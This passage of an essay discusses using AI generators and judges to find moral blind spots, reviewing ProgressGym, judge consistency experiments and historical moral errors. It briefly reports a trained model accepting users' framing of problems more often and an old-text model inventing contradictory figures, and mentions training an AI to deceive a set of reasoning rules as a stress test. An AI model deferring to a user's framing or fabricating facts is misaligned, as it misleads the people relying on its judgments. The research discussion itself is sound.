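| Lifelong, no projection | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
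| Projection one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Projection two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

A method that makes no predictions got the highest Predict score. Projecting two centuries ahead did best on Coevolve, but its advantage is tiny, since the lifelong method reached 38.65 when the researchers trained with a separate reward score. That kind of training also gave erratic results. Its Predict scores ranged from 5.1 to 29.5, with the two-century projection highest, and both projections failed on Coevolve because the systems could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive, which seems right. No later study appears to have reported better results.

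The models standing in for past centuries are also less historical than they sound. Each started as a modern model and was trained on old documents that another modern model had cleaned and put into modern English. When asked how God and the king are related, the thirteenth-century model produced the answer that in many monarchies the king is often considered God's appointee, which sounds more like an encyclopedia than a person of that time. On some basic moral concerns, the models for all nine centuries produced much the same answers. A system could therefore score fairly well without tracking any change, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent.

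Even with better models, a projection could only shift support among answers that somebody has already written down, because the questions and answer options are the same for every century. If nobody thought to ask about the library steps, no projection will include them. Qiu and colleagues also recognise this limit. They say that new concepts seem to have been a main force in past moral progress, and suggest that AI systems might help to find them through moral philosophy instead.

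Another objection is that a trend is not necessarily an improvement. In the funding proposal *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, Qiu says that human values have made huge and continual progress over the past thousand years. The ProgressGym paper describes its approach as neutral about the direction of progress, but its Predict challenge gives more credit for resembling later centuries, whatever people believed then, which amounts to assuming that later is better.

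A forecaster in 1700 could have seen two centuries of growth in the Atlantic slave trade and predicted more. Indiana passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and many other US states followed. By 1927, when the Supreme Court approved Virginia's law, a forecaster could reasonably have expected eugenics to prevail and thought its critic Chesterton behind the times.

Such detours may matter less over nine centuries than over twenty years. Eugenics rose and fell within a century, so it would hardly appear in ProgressGym's steps. The longer span helps less with the slave trade, which lasted longer than most trends anyone would want to project. In any case, we call these episodes detours because we judge them by our own values, and a search for blind spots is supposed to test those values.

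Knowing why opinion changed would help. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in individual people's moral preferences, such as those that come from thinking over all the information, from changes that an AI system should perhaps ignore. It concludes that telling them apart requires understanding what caused the change. Old books often show that people stopped defending a practice, but they are much less reliable evidence of whether an argument persuaded those people or the practice had stopped being profitable.

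Future trends may be even harder to interpret, because language models now influence what people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and finds that the variety of concepts fell around the release of new model versions. The researchers regard this as partial support for the idea that people and models reinforce each other's beliefs. If they are right, a projection from 2020s text would partly reflect the models' habits.

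A projection can still be a useful source of cases, as long as nobody treats it as evidence about which of them are right. Suppose the projection is that people will eventually condemn large inheritances. The generator can write a story about two babies born in the same ward on the same night, one of whom already owns a street of houses. Whoever runs the search should then give the judge the story without the projection.

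## Ways to judge cases that present opinion would dismiss

A wider search doesn't help if the judge still relies on the opinions of its time. Suppose a better generator produces fifty stories about the library steps where the old one produced none, and a judge in 1930 dismisses each one on the grounds that nobody can expect a library to suit invalids. The search still misses the flaw, and the principle now looks better tested because the records list fifty more failed objections.

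A more lenient judge might not help. Opus accepted about twice as many objections as the average human in Drucker and Mahowald's game. But a judge that accepts a muddled objection about games can still reject a moral objection that sounds absurd to people of its time. Whoever runs the search needs to know why the judge dismisses a case and whether the reason is good.

### Two questions for the judge

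A judge who rejects an objection may mean that the principle doesn't imply the verdict in question, or that it does and the verdict is acceptable. It helps to ask separately whether the principle implies the verdict and whether the verdict is wrong.

Once the terms are clear, anyone can check the answer to the first question, even a judge with no sympathy for the person in the case. A man who can't climb the library steps is allowed to enter under the same rules as everyone else, so the library principle implies that the library treats him fairly.

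The principle about harm and convenience needs more care because "has a right" is ambiguous. If it means a moral right, a judge can answer any awkward case by claiming that somebody's right was violated, and no case can refute the principle. It is better to fix a narrower meaning in advance, such as a right that law or custom recognises. The principle then clearly permits what the slave-owning household did, and the judge has to decide whether that is acceptable.

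Software can do some of the checking. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took moral dilemmas from four classic novels and had a language model write each one as logical formulas. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then checked whether the two conflicting duties in each dilemma could be fulfilled separately but not together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers note that the solver checks the formulas, not the novel, and covers the conflict, "not its resolution".

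A model may also misapply a principle, and there is limited evidence about this. *Position* (2026), a review of tests of moral reasoning in AI, finds that these tests mostly measure whether models share people's values, not whether they can identify and correctly apply moral principles. It would be sensible to try the judging model first on a few dozen cases where the principle's implication is obvious.

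The second question requires moral judgment. The judge should see only the story when answering it, because reading a plausible principle first may bias the judge toward defending it.

### Testing the ground for a dismissal

If the judge finds the verdict acceptable, the person running the search can test the ground for the dismissal, meaning the reason the judge gives for it:

1. Record the ground as a general sentence that could apply to other cases.
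2. Apply it to cases where nearly everyone agrees on the verdict. If it would excuse something plainly wrong, strike it out.
3. Ask whether it would have excused a past wrong that people now condemn. If so, strike it out unless the judge can point to a relevant difference.
4. If the judge has nothing left except that most people accept the practice, keep the case for human review.

The third step can discard good reasons for dismissing a case. Into the 1980s, surgeons sometimes operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that babies hardly felt pain. "It can't feel pain" helped to excuse this wrong because doctors were mistaken about babies, but it is still a good reason not to worry about carrots. When a reason excused a past wrong only because people had the facts wrong, the right response is to keep the reason and check the facts of the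 new case.

Common opinion is also some evidence. For example, most people are right that they should return what they borrow. A case that reaches the fourth step has not yet refuted anything.

A model's stated reason for dismissing a case may not be what produced its verdict. Machidon and colleagues warn against treating such reasons as direct evidence of how models reasoned. One check is to change the story so that the stated reason no longer applies. If the model still dismisses the case, the dismissal didn't depend on that reason. A fluent model can keep inventing new reasons, so it is worth deciding beforehand how many it may offer.

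### A move for a bigger garden

One cell of the grid for the principle about harm and convenience combines a young child, the loss of a home, being in someone's care, and an act. Suppose the generator writes this story for it. Ada is nine and lives next door to her grandmother, who has looked after her every afternoon since she was a baby. Her parents want a bigger garden, so they move the family four hundred miles away without asking her. She is miserable for years and rarely sees her grandmother.

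The move seriously harms Ada, who didn't consent to it, and her parents gain only convenience. But law and custom give a child no right to stay in a particular house or near a particular grandmother. If the principle is meant as a full account of this kind of wrong, it permits the move, which answers the first question.

Most people today would probably find nothing wrong with the move, so a judge that follows their opinion will dismiss the case. Its first reason might be that children get over these things. That reason is not enough, because nobody may break someone's arm for the sake of a garden, even though people get over broken arms too.

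The judge might then reply that parents decide where a family lives. But husbands once decided where a couple lived, and many people thought a wife had no right to object. The cases do differ, because a nine-year-old, unlike a grown woman, can't make such decisions well. So the judge's third ground is that parents decide because Ada is too young to.

A man who manages the affairs of an aunt with dementia also makes decisions for someone who can't make them herself. If he moved her four hundred miles from her friends to suit his hobbies, nearly everyone would say he had abused his position. Somebody has to decide for her, but that doesn't entitle him to put his own convenience first.

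The judge's fourth ground is better. Ada's parents have to live in the house too, so their wishes also count. Suppose a woman shares her home with a father who has dementia. She thinks hard about what he will lose, then moves for a job she would enjoy more. Most people would allow that, so the ground passes. But it only permits the parents to weigh their garden against Ada's loss, not to ignore her loss.

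If the parents thought seriously about what Ada would lose and moved anyway, the judge has a respectable reason to dismiss the case. If they never considered it, the only ground left for dismissing it is that parents do this all the time, so the case goes to human reviewers. One reviewer might say that the parents were thoughtless but did not wrong Ada. If the others decide that they did wrong her, they have accepted a counterexample, and the principle needs a clause about what people owe to those in their care. That clause would also cover the man left all afternoon in a stained shirt.

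### A consistent judge can still be a bad one

This procedure relies on treating like cases alike, but an experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggests caution about training a model to be more consistent. They had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, argue each of their 156 dilemmas from five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. The model wrote eight answers to each of the 780 prompts, then compared every pair of answers in both orders and picked the better argument. The researchers rewarded the winning answers in training, hoping that a model that argued better would also judge better.

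The trained model became more consistent. On 680 ambiguous moral choices, swapping the order of the options reversed the original model's verdict 14.3% of the time and the trained model's 6.6%. The trained model also gave blunter advice. But on 1,391 posts from people seeking advice, the share of replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. The model sided with whoever told the story about as often as before, 44.0% of the time compared with 45.3%. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%.

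The greater consistency didn't carry over to judging arguments. When the researchers swapped the order of two human-written arguments, the trained model changed its preference 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%.

The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach them from the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt. They trained only one small model, and each version only once, so larger models may behave differently. Adding four chosen worked examples to the original model's prompt carried a similar risk. It cut reversals to 2.1%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies.

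A generator frames every case it writes, so a judge of this kind could approve a bad objection or dismiss a good one because of how the story begins. One precaution is to tell each story twice, from different sides, such as Ada's and her parents'. If the verdict changes with the narrator, it shouldn't count as a judgment of the case.

### Judges trained on different text

A second judge may accept a case that the first one dismisses if the two were trained on different text. A model trained on classical Chinese, such as Liu's, might judge that Ada's parents wronged the grandmother, whom the generator hadn't treated as a victim. Nobody seems to have tried this, and existing models of this kind may be too weak to follow the story.

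Models trained on different text also make different errors. When Kocur gave the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" to two models trained on old Polish text, the smaller one described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger one invented population figures that contradicted each other. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model produced a birth notice. A model's prejudices may therefore stay hidden until it judges a case that touches on them. Letting such a model reject a principle by itself would be reckless, but it could safely send a case that would otherwise be dismissed to a human reviewer.

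Changing the language of the prompt takes less work. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' moral judgments depend on the language of the prompt and match people's views well in some languages and poorly in others. A verdict that changes with the language is worth rechecking, although the model may just be worse at one of the languages.

Using models from several companies might also help a little. Huang and colleagues found that such models had almost identical values, but *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that companies' models differed systematically in how they weighted moral concerns. It also found that more capable models departed further from the average answers of a sample of US adults. These results are preliminary because they rest on few questions and responses. A departure from average opinion could also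 be in the wrong direction.

A majority vote would discard whatever an unusual judge adds. Kohli found that better ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that panels of models lost through shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues propose giving less weight to agreement among judges that tend to err together, but their method needs trusted answers to identify those judges, and no such answers are available for present blind spots.

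A search could keep any case that at least one judge accepts. If three judges each independently accept 5% of bad cases, the search keeps about 14% of bad cases (1 − 0.95³). It also keeps more good cases if the judges have different blind spots.

### Asking the people affected

In 1930, the quickest way to learn what was wrong with library steps was to ask someone who couldn't climb them. Testimony is particularly useful for exposing false claims about what people want. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman recalls the argument that women shouldn't be allowed into some profession because they didn't want to enter it. He calls this absurd, because if women hadn't wanted to enter, there would have been no point in keeping them out. Those in power may ignore such testimony, which is partly why Anderson trusts organised contention more,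 but someone running a search can at least ask for it.

Testimony is better evidence of harm than of wrongdoing. A grocer could truthfully describe how a supermarket harmed her, and most people would still think it did her no wrong. People also get used to bad treatment, so a woman who says she doesn't mind may have stopped expecting anything better. Testimony can help settle whether the harm was serious and whether the victim consented, but whoever judges the case still needs to test the reasons for calling the harm acceptable.

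A model playing the part of the victim is no substitute for asking the people affected. Yakura and colleagues warn that talking with a model trained on old text doesn't establish what people of that time believed. Similarly, a modern model's imitation of a disabled reader doesn't establish what disabled readers think, and researchers can ask them directly.

Some of those affected can't speak for themselves, and the best substitute for their testimony depends on who they are. People with dementia and people who have died may have made their wishes known earlier. Adults can describe what it was like to be moved as children, though what happened to them later will affect how they remember it. Researchers can learn something about how much a caged animal wants something by measuring how heavy a door it will push to get it. Carers often know a great deal, but they may also benefit from the practice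 being judged, just as the slave-owners who called their slaves stubborn benefited from slavery.

People not yet born have left no evidence of their wishes. Someone can argue on their behalf, but that is another present-day opinion. The records should show that nobody could ask them, so that a later reader doesn't mistake their silence for consent.

### Choosing methods by their record on checkable questions

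Shulman also proposes a way to choose how AI systems should reason about questions whose answers nobody can check. Researchers would write down rules of good reasoning, have AIs follow different sets of them, and measure how well each set works on questions with known answers. They would then pick a small, simple set that does well, because a long enough list of rules could encode the answers. Next, they would test these rules by training an AI to deceive them while obeying the rules. Finally, they would apply the rules that pass to harder questions, including philosophical ones.

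Bentham's Bulldog calls this "the Carl plan" and thinks it is arguably the most promising way to get AIs to do philosophy. In his version, the AIs differ in, for example, how much weight they give to intuitions and to simplicity.

Shulman's best evidence comes from science, where he says perhaps half of the studies in leading journals replicate, meaning that a repeat gives the same result. Some journals now accept studies before the results are known, and he says these replicate about as well as they should. A procedural rule can therefore remove a bias even when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Someone searching for counterexamples could likewise fix the meaning of the principle, the list of settled cases and the number of permitted grounds before seeing any objections.

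Another of his rules is to imagine that the people involved have swapped places. Suppose Ada is grown up and moves her frail mother four hundred miles away from her mother's friends for the sake of a garden. A judge that condemns this but not the original case has to explain why a child's loss counts for less.

The plan looks strongest against cases that people explain away, because explaining them away depends on false beliefs about the facts. An AI chosen for its accuracy would presumably have understood better than Sepúlveda how the Mexicans governed themselves. But it could have got every fact right and still agreed with him that clever people may rule slow-witted ones by force, and no forecast would have counted against that view. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that superintelligent AIs would at least start from better intuitions, because they would be free of the usual human biases.

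In the comments on an essay at Forethought, a reader argued that we should adjust for the differences between checkable and uncheckable subjects. The reply was that the AIs should also have to give the right answers to uncheckable questions where we are confident of them. This is a reasonable addition for most of philosophy. In a search for blind spots, however, it has the same weakness as letting human philosophers grade the AIs, because the answers we are confident of would include the mistakes of our own time. The reader preferred to ask whether the rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. That avoids relying on a list of confident answers, but people today would still decide what is plausible.

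Researchers could instead use past moral errors as the checkable questions and pick the rules that lead a vintage model to reject the most errors. Shulman suggests a similar test for science, such as whether an AI could forecast quantum mechanics from what people knew in 1900. He also notes that there are few independent historical tests, and that an AI corrected on quantum mechanics has already learned something about nuclear weapons. Moral reforms are connected in the same way, since many of the arguments against slavery also apply to the subjection of wives. A few dozen connected examples might let researchers rule out some bad methods, but not reliably pick the best of a hundred.

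### The cost of a looser judge

All of these methods keep more good cases but also let through more bad ones. Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 cases and 5 of them expose a blind-spot flaw. A judge that follows present opinion might keep none of the 5. A looser judge might keep 4 of them, along with 15% of the other 995, or about 149. Human reviewers would then receive 153 cases, only 4 of which (2.6%) expose such a flaw. At 20 minutes per case, the review would take 51 hours.

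That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a principle that matters. At the same rates, a search with 10,000 cases would take 510 hours, or about three months of work for one person. Grouping cases that contain the same objection in different words would probably save much of this time.

Boredom may be a bigger problem than the time reviewing takes. Reviewers see about 37 bad cases for every good one, and someone who has just rejected thirty in a row will be inclined to reject the next. Mixing in a few disguised cases of past wrongs would show whether reviewers are still paying attention.

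Reviewers are also influenced by the opinions of their time. If they recognise only half of the 4 real cases and wrongly accept 5% of the 149 bad ones, they will accept about nine cases, two of them real. So a case that passes both the judge and the reviewers may well be mistaken.

Reviewers can correct many of the judge's errors. They can reject a story that depends on an impossible fact, notice that a reason is silly, or call someone who uses a wheelchair. After thinking for twenty minutes, they may also reach a different verdict from the one they would have given in a survey.

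AI searches for moral counterexamples have no reliable way to pick out the causes that later generations will take up. In The Root's *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah looks for signs that a practice will be condemned. His first sign is that people have already heard the arguments against it, which can't help with an objection nobody has made. He also warns that it can be hard to tell at the time whether a movement is like abolition or like Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol.

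Reviewers can sometimes catch an error they share if it conflicts with their other beliefs. Las Casas argued that heretics could be coerced because of their pledge at baptism. A reviewer in 1550 could have tested that reasoning on marriage. Church law let people whose parents had betrothed them as small children refuse the match when they were old enough, so a promise made on a child's behalf didn't always bind the adult. This might not have changed the reviewer's mind about heretics, but it would have been a reason to keep the case.

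The same test would have done little to discredit Aristotle's defence of slavery, because the settled cases a Greek reviewer would have used, such as wives and tame animals, all seemed to support his argument.
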